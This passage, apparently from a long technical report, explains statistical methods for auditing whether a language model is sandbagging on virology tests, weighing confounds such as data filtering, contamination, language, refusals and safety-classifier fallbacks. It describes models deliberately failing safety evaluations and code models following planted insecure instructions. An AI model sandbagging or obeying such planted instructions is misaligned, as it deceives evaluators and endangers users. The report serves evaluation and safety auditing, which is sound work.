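An auditor who used twelve versions of one model would therefore wrongly flag three times as many ordinary models as intended, and nothing in the regression output would show it. These false alarms increase when the reference models resemble each other more than they resemble the suspect model. If the suspect is as closely related to the reference models as they are to each other, whatever they all share cancels out. A weakness that every model has because the web contains little virology also cancels out.

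Paquin and Jain had the same problem with questions instead of models. MMLU has 14,042 questions, but its creators wrote them in blocks by subject, so Paquin and Jain say the effective sample size is closer to 57, the number of subjects. They tested whether nine features of a question's text affected its difficulty differently in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Five of the nine differences were significant after correction for multiple tests when they treated the questions as independent, but only one was when they resampled whole subjects.

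The evidence on how strongly the residuals of related models are correlated is indirect and mixed. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" finding suggests that families have distinct profiles, as does Smola's finding that predictions usually got worse when he held back a whole family. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that removing a model's siblings had only a weak effect on accuracy. None of them measured the correlation on a single topic, so the 0.5 in the table is only an illustration.

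The auditor should report the number of model families as well as the number of models. It is safer to define a family by its base model than by the company that released it, since a version of Meta's Llama that another company fine-tuned still belongs to the Llama family. Even then, the family count may be too high, because developers don't always disclose that they distilled a model from someone else's.

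If there are enough families, the simplest solution is to use the model from each family whose control score is closest to the suspect's. Twelve models from twelve families are far more useful than twelve from three. Averaging the results within each family is less suitable, because the suspect is a single model and an average of four models varies less than a single model does. The auditor can repeat the test with a different model from each family to see whether the result changes. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people who have difficulty recognising faces, made a similar check by comparing each person with young controls, older controls and both groups together. The classifications were the same each time.

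The bootstrap needs a similar adjustment. Dekoninck and colleagues resampled their 20 reference models individually, although several were Llama models and several came from Mistral. Resampling whole families would better show how much the result depends on which developers are in the set.

### Item response theory with few models

Analysing individual answers does not solve a shortage of reference models. With twelve reference models, each question has only twelve answers from which to estimate its difficulty. If six are right, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.58 logits, so the question could plausibly be easy or hard for models at that level. Much of this error cancels out in a total over 400 questions, but it does more harm to checks that depend on which questions a model missed.

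In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulated data to study the problem. They pointed out that test designers developed the standard IRT tools for exams with many people and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. The models' abilities may also cluster instead of following a bell curve. They took question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated answers under three IRT models, and tried to recover the values they had used with four estimation methods, covering 18,000 combinations of conditions.

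The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable results about both the questions and the models' ranking when the set of models was small or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. An auditor's reference set is likely to have both problems. It is small, and if the auditor has chosen it well, most of its models are close to the suspect model in ability and a few are much stronger or weaker.

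Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, got much more encouraging results from simulations with only 8 to 12 systems. Even when many results were missing, IRT rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.99 with the true rankings. However, Kang gave each system 200 to 1,000 attempts at every task it faced, and generated the results from the same formula he then fitted. Apart from luck, every system did exactly as well on each task as its ability implied, and none had the individual strengths and weaknesses that make up most of the residual spread in the worked example. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how many real models an auditor needs to measure those strengths and weaknesses.

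Estimates of question difficulty from a much larger set of models would be more reliable. When Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models at random and estimated difficulties separately in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. Some of that agreement must come from closely related models being in both halves, but 500 models are enough to tell easy questions from hard ones. An auditor who can use questions whose difficulties were estimated with such a set could keep those difficulties fixed and use the dozen reference models only to measure how much ordinary models vary on virology.

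### With one or two reference models

Sometimes only one or two other models are close enough to the suspect to be useful, for example when the suspect is stronger than almost every other available model. Two reference models are too few for the regression, because a line passes exactly through any two points and leaves no residuals from which to estimate the spread.

The auditor can save a degree of freedom by assuming a slope of 1, as in the test of differences above. With three reference models, this lowers the smallest significant shortfall from 7.3 residual spreads to 3.4. With two, the test is possible but very weak. For example, if one reference model scores 0.2 logits lower on virology than on the controls and the other scores 0.4 lower, a suspect model with 75% on the controls would be expected to score 69% on virology. Its shortfall would be significant only if it scored about 43%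 or less.

With a single reference model, the auditor can calculate a gap but can't estimate how large an ordinary gap is. The auditor can borrow a residual spread, for example from an earlier audit that used more models. If that spread is 0.25 logits and the auditor treats it as exact, the smallest significant shortfall is 2.3 residual spreads, or about 14 points. This is larger than in the last row of the table because the gap includes the quirks of two models. The result depends on the borrowed spread, which may be too low if developers treat virology differently from the topics it came from.

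Another option is to rely on the suspect's own profile and let the topics take the place of the reference models. The auditor tests the suspect and the one reference model on virology and, say, 19 control topics, then subtracts the reference model's logit from the suspect's on each. This removes the difficulty of each topic. If the suspect leads by an average of 0.3 logits on the control topics, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and trails by 0.3 on virology, Crawford and Howell's formula gives

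t = (−0.3 − 0.3) / (0.25 × √(1 + 1/19)) = −2.34

With 18 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.016. This shows that virology is unusual for this pair of models, but not which model is responsible. The reference model may be exceptionally good at virology because its developer trained it on a lot of biology. The test also assumes that the two models' relative strength varies no more on virology than on the control topics, and that the control topics are not closely related. If the nineteen control topics include five branches of law, they are not independent, just as twelve models from three families are not.

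A person-fit check on the suspect model's pattern of answers can provide some independent evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their IRT model to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions. If an auditor uses questions already calibrated on that scale, the check needs no new reference models, because the published answers supply both the difficulties and the cutoff. An auditor with fewer than about five unrelated reference models should give the gap's p-value little weight and treat the gap as a reason to run checks like this one.

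## Gaps caused by training data and language

Adding more reference models can make an auditor more certain that a virology score is unusually low, but it won't explain why. The cause may be the training data. The suspect model's training data may have included little virology, or fewer multiple-choice questions than the reference models' data did. The test questions may have been in the reference models' training data. Or the suspect model may answer virology questions well, but mainly in another language.

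### When the training data lacks a subject

A language model learns obscure facts from the few documents that contain them, so it will score low on a subject if most of those documents are missing from its training data. Outsiders rarely know how much text about a subject such as virology a model was trained on, so the clearest measurements come from researchers who deliberately removed a subject from the training data.

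In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch with the same design, size (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict filter then removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. The milder filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 5%.

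The researchers then gave the models WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of this kind of biology. They removed the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 questions.

| | Unfiltered model | Milder filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology (WMDP-Bio) | 43.6% | 33.9% | −9.7 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7% | 44.7% | −1.0 |
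| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.6% | 76.7% | +0.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.2% | 55.8% | +0.6 |

The filtered model's low score on one dangerous topic and normal scores elsewhere match the pattern an auditor would expect from sandbagging. But the model is answering as well as it can, and it lacks the knowledge because its developers deliberately removed it. The unfiltered model could produce much the same scores by deliberately spoiling about one in five of its correct biology answers, so the two cases can't be distinguished from these scores alone.

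The model's score fell by 9.7 points, but its knowledge fell by more, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this rough formula, the unfiltered model knew about 25% of the answers and the filtered one about 12%, so filtering removed about half of what the model knew.

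These are weak models by current standards. If filtering removed the same share of knowledge from a model that would otherwise score 70%, its score would fall to about 47%. That is a drop of nearly 1 logit, four times the residual spread in the worked example, which a comparison with twelve reference models would easily flag. The actual drop in the weak models, after subtracting their small drop on MMLU, was only 0.37 logits, which the same comparison would not flag.

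A filtered model can also score well above 25% on a badly designed test. On the full WMDP-Bio test, which includes questions that are easy to guess, the model with the strict filter scored 40%. Three other models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. A score of 40% on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model knows a good deal of biology and is holding some of it back.

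Giving a model the missing information can help distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, did badly even when the abstract gave them the answer. Missing data therefore can't fully explain why a model fails this open-book test. Passing is weaker evidence that the model only lacks data, because a sandbagging model can repeat an answer the auditor has just supplied without revealing what it knows.

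Further training is more informative, if the auditor has enough access to the model to do it. Knowledge that returns after a little unrelated training was probably already in the model. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't improve. The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology text.

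O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering should lower scores most on fact-heavy tests.

The auditor can ask the developer what it filtered. Public documents probably won't give enough detail, since O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful data but none had specified what they removed, how much, or how they measured the effect. An auditor with more authority could ask for the list of key terms, the share of documents removed and the scores of a model trained without the filter. The auditor can then test the developer's account by checking whether the shortfall is largest on questions about the filtered material and small in neighbouring parts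 of biology, as it should be if filtering caused it.

### Unequal practice at the test

A model can also lose points because it was trained on few tasks like those on the test. Some developers include instructions and sample questions in the main training data, and others choose their data partly by checking which mixture gives better benchmark scores. Neither practice requires training on the actual test questions.

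Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They released the first version in July 2024, and the models they studied are now old, but the problem they identified isn't tied to those models. They compared 56 base models, which are models before post-training, and fitted this formula to their scores:

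score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is training compute, c is the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, those models gained a lead over older models without it, similar to the newer models' original lead.

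Memorised test questions probably weren't the main reason for the lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally don't list the answer options in the question. Instead, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the text. The newer models had no clear lead with this method. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models were mainly better at handling the format.

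Much of this effect cancels out if the control topics and virology use the same format. It distorts the comparison when the formats differ, or when practice helps more on one than on the other. Suppose an auditor uses MMLU as the control and GSM8K as the disputed topic, and compares an older suspect model with newer reference models trained with equal compute. The suspect would be 7 points behind on the control and 19 points behind on the topic, which would look like a 12-point shortfall in mathematics.

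Benchmarks also rank models more similarly when every model gets the same training before each test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained each of 61 models on the same examples for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. After this training, one component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This suggests that some of a model's apparent strengths and weaknesses come from unequal preparation for the tests.

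The improvement was smaller for the subjects closest to virology. Agreement between the science and medical benchmarks rose from 0.67 to 0.76. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the effect on today's strongest models is uncertain.

An auditor who can train the models could use the same remedy, with practice questions in the right format but on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues checked their filtering result this way, training the filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions after removing any that their keyword filter caught. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology test, and the gap between them went from 9.7 to 9.8 points. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge rather than practice with the format.

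A gap that closes after this training is harder to interpret. The model may have needed the practice, or the extra training may have stopped it from deliberately giving wrong answers. Testing the models in a second format helps and requires no training. If the virology shortfall appears only when the questions list their answer options, unfamiliarity with the format is the more likely explanation. However, a developer could also have trained a model to fail only multiple-choice tests.

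### Reference models that have seen the questions

If the reference models were trained on the virology questions, the expected score will be too high, and an honest suspect's score can look too low. The table shows how much contamination causes a false alarm. In this invented case, the suspect model is honest and scores 68.4% on virology, exactly the score expected from the twelve reference models in the worked example if none had been trained on the questions. Training on the questions raises a reference model's score by 0.6 logits, or about 11 percentage points at this level. The p-values are approximate and assume that contamination is unrelated to a model's control score.

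| Reference models that have seen the questions | Expected score | False shortfall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 12 | 68.4% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 4 of 12 | 72.5% | 4 points | 0.32 |
| 10 of 12 | 78.1% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| All 12 | 79.7% | 11 points | 0.02 |

Even with ten contaminated reference models, the test would not flag the suspect at a 5% cutoff. The two clean reference models score so much lower than the others that they increase the residual spread, which makes the suspect's shortfall look less unusual. A false alarm is likely only when nearly all the reference models have seen the questions, which could happen with a well-known benchmark that has been online for years. The model wrongly flagged would be one whose developer had taken care to keep benchmark questions out of the training data.

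*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check for overlap between training and test data. The researchers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. An auditor can't run this check on other companies' training data, but can ask the developers of the reference models whether they ran it.

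New virology questions are the best remedy for contamination. If contamination caused the gap, the reference models will do worse on the new questions while the suspect does about as well as before, and the gap will close. An auditor who has to use a public test is safer choosing reference models whose training data ends before the test was published. When O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions that models could answer from the options alone, they chose Llama 3.3 as one of their three models partly because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

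### Questions in the wrong language

A virology test in English measures a model's English as well as its knowledge of virology. If the model's English is generally poor, its control scores fall too, and much of the effect cancels out. A gap remains if the virology questions require better English than the control questions, perhaps because they contain more technical terms. A gap also remains if the model learned virology in another language and can't fully use that knowledge in English.

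Translation changes the difficulty of some questions much more than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used about 100 models to test for differential item functioning between English and other languages. To remove the effect of a language being harder overall, it first aligned the difficulty scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. It then tested whether each remaining question had become easier or harder relative to the others.

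On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions behaved differently from their English versions, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU the average was 31.8% and the range was 21% to 69%, with Swahili the highest. The average shift, up or down, was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. A shift of 1.5 logits would change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 18% or 82%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger ones may cope better with translation.

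These shifts matter most when an auditor compares scores from different languages, such as a suspect model's results in Chinese with reference models' published results in English. Many of the shifts would cancel out in a long test. If shifts as large as those on MMLU were random in direction, they would move the average by only about 0.1 logits over 400 questions, but by nearly 0.3 over 50, which is more than the residual spread in the worked example. Science and medicine questions kept their order of difficulty somewhat better than questions in other subjects, so a virology test may be somewhat less affected.

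Language can also affect whether a model gives a usable answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models personality and attitude questionnaires in English and Chinese. In English, 17.2% of the items had no valid answer, compared with 9.5% in Chinese. An auditor who tests in two languages should therefore count missing answers separately for each.

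The language in which a model learned a fact matters too. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied this with roughly 80 models and 13 languages other than English. They asked questions about local culture and questions that required no local knowledge, each in English and in the local language. With an item response model, they then calculated another difference in differences:

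knowledge advantage = (local questions: local language − English) − (neutral questions: local language − English)

The second bracket measures how well the model handles the language. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of how much easier it is for the model to use local knowledge in the local language. For Chinese, the results in logits were:

| | Local questions, Chinese minus English | Neutral questions, Chinese minus English | Knowledge advantage |
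|---|---|---|---|
| Models built in China | +1.07 | −0.37 | +1.44 |
| Other models | +0.28 | −0.46 | +0.74 |

Across all 13 languages, the models were on average 0.79 logits worse on neutral questions in the local language, but the knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. A model could therefore have a good deal of local knowledge and still score low on local questions in the local language.

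Translation may account for part of that advantage. The neutral questions came from MMLU, which is originally in English, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English from the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language scores on neutral questions and the English scores on local ones, and both errors make the knowledge advantage look larger. Native speakers removed poor translations, but the researchers still assumed that each question was equally difficult in both languages, which was often untrue of the MMLU and MGSM questions. But translation alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups of models in the table, because they answered the same questions.

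### A model that learned its virology in Chinese

Suppose the suspect model in the worked example learned mainly from Chinese text, including Chinese virology textbooks, while its twelve reference models learned mainly from English text. The suspect model scored 55% on virology in English, 13 points below its expected score.

The auditor has translators prepare Chinese versions of the control and virology questions. The auditor also finds six more reference models, from six different developers, that learned mainly from Chinese text, and tests all 19 models in both languages. These are the invented results in logits, with averages for the two groups of reference models:

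| | Controls, English | Virology, English | Controls, Chinese | Virology, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Twelve trained mainly in English | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Six trained mainly in Chinese | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The auditor calculates an expected score for each language and group, using the same slope of 0.9 each time:

| Reference models | Test language | Expected score | Actual score | Shortfall |
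|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly in English | English | 68.4% | 55.0% | 13.4 points |
| Trained mainly in English | Chinese | 68.6% | 67.9% | 0.7 points |
| Trained mainly in Chinese | English | 59.4% | 55.0% | 4.4 points |
| Trained mainly in Chinese | Chinese | 69.6% | 67.9% | 1.7 points |

The suspect model's shortfall almost disappears when every model takes the test in Chinese. That alone doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because the reference models trained mainly in English may score lower in Chinese, which would also shrink the gap. A developer could also have trained the suspect model to fail virology questions only in English, expecting safety tests to be in English.

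The reference models trained mainly in Chinese provide the missing evidence, because they have the same difficulty with virology in English as the suspect. Compared with them, the suspect is only 4.4 points short in English. If their residual spread is also 0.25 logits, the p-value is about 0.27, up from 0.028 in the original comparison.

The formula from *The Masked Advantage* gives the same answer. Testing in Chinese instead of English raises the suspect model's virology score by 0.55 logits and its control score by 0.10, a difference of 0.45. The average difference for the six similar reference models is 0.35. If that average had been zero, the reference models would not have supported the language explanation, and the suspect model's low score in English would have remained suspicious.

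The model got 68% of the virology questions right in Chinese, so the developer should assume at least that much knowledge when making safety decisions. The developer can't rely on the 55% score in English, even if nobody meant it to mislead.

A Chinese company's model may not work better in Chinese. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that even the models built in China did better in English on neutral questions, by about 0.37 logits on average. Testing a model in both languages is therefore a better guide to its stronger language than its country of origin. The language effect may well be smaller for virology than for questions about local culture, because virology is an international subject.

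### What matched reference models can hide

In the invented example, the auditor removed a false alarm by adding reference models that had learned from similar text. But suppose the suspect and all six of those models had learned partly from the answers of one older model, whose developer had trained it to fail virology questions in English. If they had all picked up this behaviour, the scores could be exactly the same, with an expected score of 59.4% and a shortfall of 4.4 points. The auditor would then clear a model that really was underperforming.

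Reference models that closely resemble the suspect model share more of the innocent causes of a low score, but they are also more likely to share the problem the auditor is looking for. For example, if developers had filtered risky biology out of all the reference models' training data, an unfiltered suspect that deliberately scored at their level would look normal.

The safest characteristics to match models on are those that are unlikely to be the problem itself and that the auditor can confirm without the virology scores. These usually include the mix of languages, exposure to the test format and the training cutoff date. The auditor should save models matched on virology data filtering, base model or developer for a separate comparison, because those characteristics don't meet both conditions.

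Matching also reduces the number of reference models. With the residual spread and expected score from the worked example, the smallest significant shortfall is 10.9 points with twelve reference models and 13.5 with six. Closer matches may make up for this, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions tend to improve when similar models are available. Six matched models would be as sensitive as the original twelve if their residual spread were about 0.20 logits instead of 0.25.

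The auditor should report the gap against both the broad set and the matched set. If the model falls short of the broad set but not the matched set, the cause is probably something it shares with the matched models, which could be a language, a gap in their training data or a trained tendency to fail. Comparing it with more models of the same kind won't show which of these is the cause, so the auditor should turn to the developers' data records, open-book questions and tests in another language.

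## Gaps caused by post-training and refusals

A model can learn virology well and still score low on it because of what its developer did after the main training. Post-training teaches a model how to answer and what to refuse, and many developers add filters that block some questions before they reach the model. Either post-training or filters can lower a topic score by far more than the 13 points in the worked example without removing any of the model's knowledge.

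### Filters and rerouted questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automated classifiers that check every request. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that they block requests about offensive hacking and about laboratory methods or molecular mechanisms in biology, and describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps sent Fable's blocked questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. Through the API, which most evaluators used, Fable's service refused these questions unless the evaluator had switched on this fallback.

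The testing company Vals AI scored Fable with and without fallback to Opus. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Its score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without it. An auditor who saw only the results without fallback would find a shortfall of 38 points (2.4 logits) in one subject and almost none elsewhere, though a filter that Anthropic had announced caused all of it.

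The two GPQA scores also give a rough estimate of how much Fable knew. The 37.6-point difference between them comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so Fable refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly itself. Since Fable answered no more than 62.4% of the questions, its accuracy on those was at least 89%.

Rerouting can also distort the reference models' scores. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all biology questions, so with the fallback on, Fable's virology score would mostly reflect Opus 4.8's answers, while its law and history scores would still reflect its own. Fable would then show a false shortfall in virology, and if Opus 4.8 was also a reference model, the auditor would count Opus's knowledge of virology twice.

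A developer's published refusal rate doesn't reliably predict how often a model will refuse in a test. Anthropic said that Fable fell back to Opus in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions.

In longer tasks, a model can also refuse after it has started work. LatchBio, which sells software for biologists, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came partway through an analysis, typically after four commands. A program that checks only the final result would record these refusals as failed analyses.

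The auditor can avoid most of this by asking the developer for a version without the filter. CAISI measured the capability of American models with their system-level safeguards off, then measured refusals separately with the safeguards on. Refusals learned in training remain in both cases. System-level safeguards can change a score greatly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on the coding test ProgramBench, while Fable 5 would have scored zero without a fallback because its classifiers blocked the tasks.

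### Cautious answers, unlearning and specialisation

Post-training also affects whether a model guesses. Suppose two models each know half the answers on a four-option test. One guesses at the rest and scores 62.5%, while the other says it isn't sure and scores 50%. Claude Opus 5, for example, often answers even when it is uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Instructing every model to choose an option removes much of the difference if they all comply.

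On open-ended questions, a cautious model may respond but leave out the details that earn marks. When CAISI tested safeguards on sensitive biology questions, it recorded whether a model complied and what share of the relevant keywords its response contained. An auditor could use both measures but would also need to check whether the answers were correct, which CAISI's test didn't assess.

The layout of an answer can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt from its developer that asked for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. This is another reason to use the same prompts throughout.

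Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. One common method trains the model to predict text on that subject badly, while continuing normal training on other text to preserve its other knowledge. The model can then score like one that never saw the material, but the knowledge may still be there, as O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about what someone with access to the model's parameters could recover. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as microbiology, which makes those subjects even less suitable as controls.

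Specialisation can create a gap even when the virology score hasn't fallen. Suppose coding is one of four equally weighted control topics, and extra training on software tasks raises a model's coding score by 0.8 logits. The control average then rises by 0.2 logits. With the slope of 0.9 from the worked example, the expected virology score rises by about 4 points, although the model knows as much virology as before. Leaving coding out of the controls prevents this rise. If the extra training has also made the model forget some virology, its actual virology score will fall.

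Published scores show that models can perform unevenly across tests, but they usually aren't enough to separate these two effects. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond, but on the software test PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 61%. We can't tell from such uneven profiles, including the one Epoch AI found in Claude models, which stage of training produced them.

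### Three numbers for refusals

Scoring refusals as wrong answers combines gaps in a model's knowledge and refusals to answer in a single number. Excluding refusals from the score hides how many there were. The auditor should report accuracy over all questions, accuracy over answered questions and the refusal rate.

In the worked example, the suspect model got 220 of the 400 virology questions right. Suppose it got 100 wrong and refused the other 80:

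- accuracy over all questions: 220 / 400 = 55%
- accuracy over answered questions: 220 / 320 = 69%
- refusal rate: 80 / 400 = 20%

The first number is the second multiplied by the share of questions answered (0.69 × 0.80 = 0.55). The expected score in that example was 68.4%, so if the reference models refused nothing, refusals could account for the whole shortfall. If the reference models also refused some questions, the auditor has to calculate the same three numbers for them and compare each with the tested model's corresponding number.

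Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The score drops to 79.03% when the 23 of 267 tasks that used a fallback model count as failures. That drop equals 16 tasks, so fallback models must have completed 16 of the 23. Fable 5.1 completed 211 of the other 244 tasks by itself, or 86.5%. All three percentages describe the test fairly, but 86.5% comes closest to measuring what Fable 5.1 can do.

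The auditor should also separate refusals from wrong answers before interpreting a score below chance. A model that refuses 80% of four-option questions and answers the rest correctly scores 20%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, even though it never chose a wrong answer.

### When the refused questions are unusual

The 69% is a fair estimate of the model's knowledge only if the 80 refused questions resemble the 320 it answered. A model may refuse mainly the hard questions, because a filter is more likely to flag detailed technical questions as dangerous than textbook ones. The 69% would then be too high.

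Comparing the models on the same 320 questions corrects for this. The table shows the expected score on those questions for an ordinary model of the suspect's capability, assuming it would get 68.4% of the full 400.

| Ordinary model's score on the 80 refused questions | Its expected score on the other 320 | Suspect model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (hard questions) | 74.3% | −5.5 points |
| 68.4% (typical questions) | 68.4% | +0.4 points |
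| 85% (easy questions) | 64.3% | +4.5 points |

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, allows a similar check. It reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable handled without help and 24.0% of all tasks, so the tasks Fable refused were evidently no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest.

This correction works for questions that are hard for every model. It can't detect a model that refuses the questions on which it is weak, perhaps because post-training taught it to decline when unsure. The auditor can still set limits on the suspect model's score. If the model knew nothing about the 80 refused questions and guessed, it would get about 20 right, for a total of 60%, and if it knew all of them, it would score 75%. Both scores are inside the 95% interval of 54.5% to 79.5% from the worked example, and even the lower one has a p-value of about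 0.10. The model's answers therefore no longer provide much reason for suspicion, whatever the refused questions were like.

The 20% refusal rate might still need explaining. If similar models refuse 2% of the same questions, the auditor should ask the developer why this one refuses ten times as many. A model can also deliberately lower its score by refusing, although refusals are easier to notice than deliberately wrong answers.

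### Comparing a model with its own base version

When a developer has published the parameters of both the base model and the finished one, the auditor can compare them directly. These invented results are in logits:

| | Control topics | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Finished model | 1.10 | 0.20 |

Post-training raised the control score by 0.20 logits and lowered the virology score by 0.45. If virology had improved as much as the controls did, the final model would have scored 0.85 logits, or 70%, on virology. It actually scored 55%, about 15 points lower, probably because of something done after the base model was trained.

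The base version has the same design, size and pretraining data as the finished model, which no outside reference model can match. Base models continue text rather than follow instructions, so evaluators usually show them a few solved questions first or measure the probability they assign to each option. The auditor should use the same method for both versions. Ordinary post-training also changes scores in some subjects more than others, and measuring how much requires comparing other developers' base and finished models.

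If the developer will share earlier checkpoints, they can help narrow down the cause. A virology score that drops during safety training suggests a different explanation from one that declines gradually during training on software tasks.

Comparing a model's scores before and after post-training doesn't reveal gaps caused by pretraining. If the developer filtered out virology documents, or if the pretraining text included an older model's deliberately wrong answers, both versions will score low and the difference between them will be about zero. That result would suggest that post-training didn't cause the low score, but it wouldn't rule out that the model learned to give wrong answers during pretraining.

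*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models to study a different fault, the tendency to follow insecure instructions planted in code. Ten open-weight models read code containing such instructions before writing more code. Between 77% and 92% of the results had security weaknesses of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without the instructions. In three matched pairs, the base and instruction-tuned versions followed the instructions at statistically equivalent rates, so instruction tuning was probably not the cause.

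An auditor who wants to say that post-training did not harm a model's performance on virology should show, as in an equivalence test, that any difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes widely reported tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in which testers kept the task the same and changed only its political context. CrowdStrike is an American security vendor with a commercial interest in findings about insecure software.

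The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws, and its accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91% on 85 responses that a person also graded. The researchers ran R1 from its published parameters, which rules out a filter in DeepSeek's app or API as the cause.

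R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrases and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this rise of 8 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%.

That example is weaker evidence than it sounds. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses to each version of the prompt. If the baseline also had 250, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the researchers had tested only that version. But they tested 120 versions besides the baseline. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the average for each or explain any correction for multiple tests. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had selected particularly bad results.

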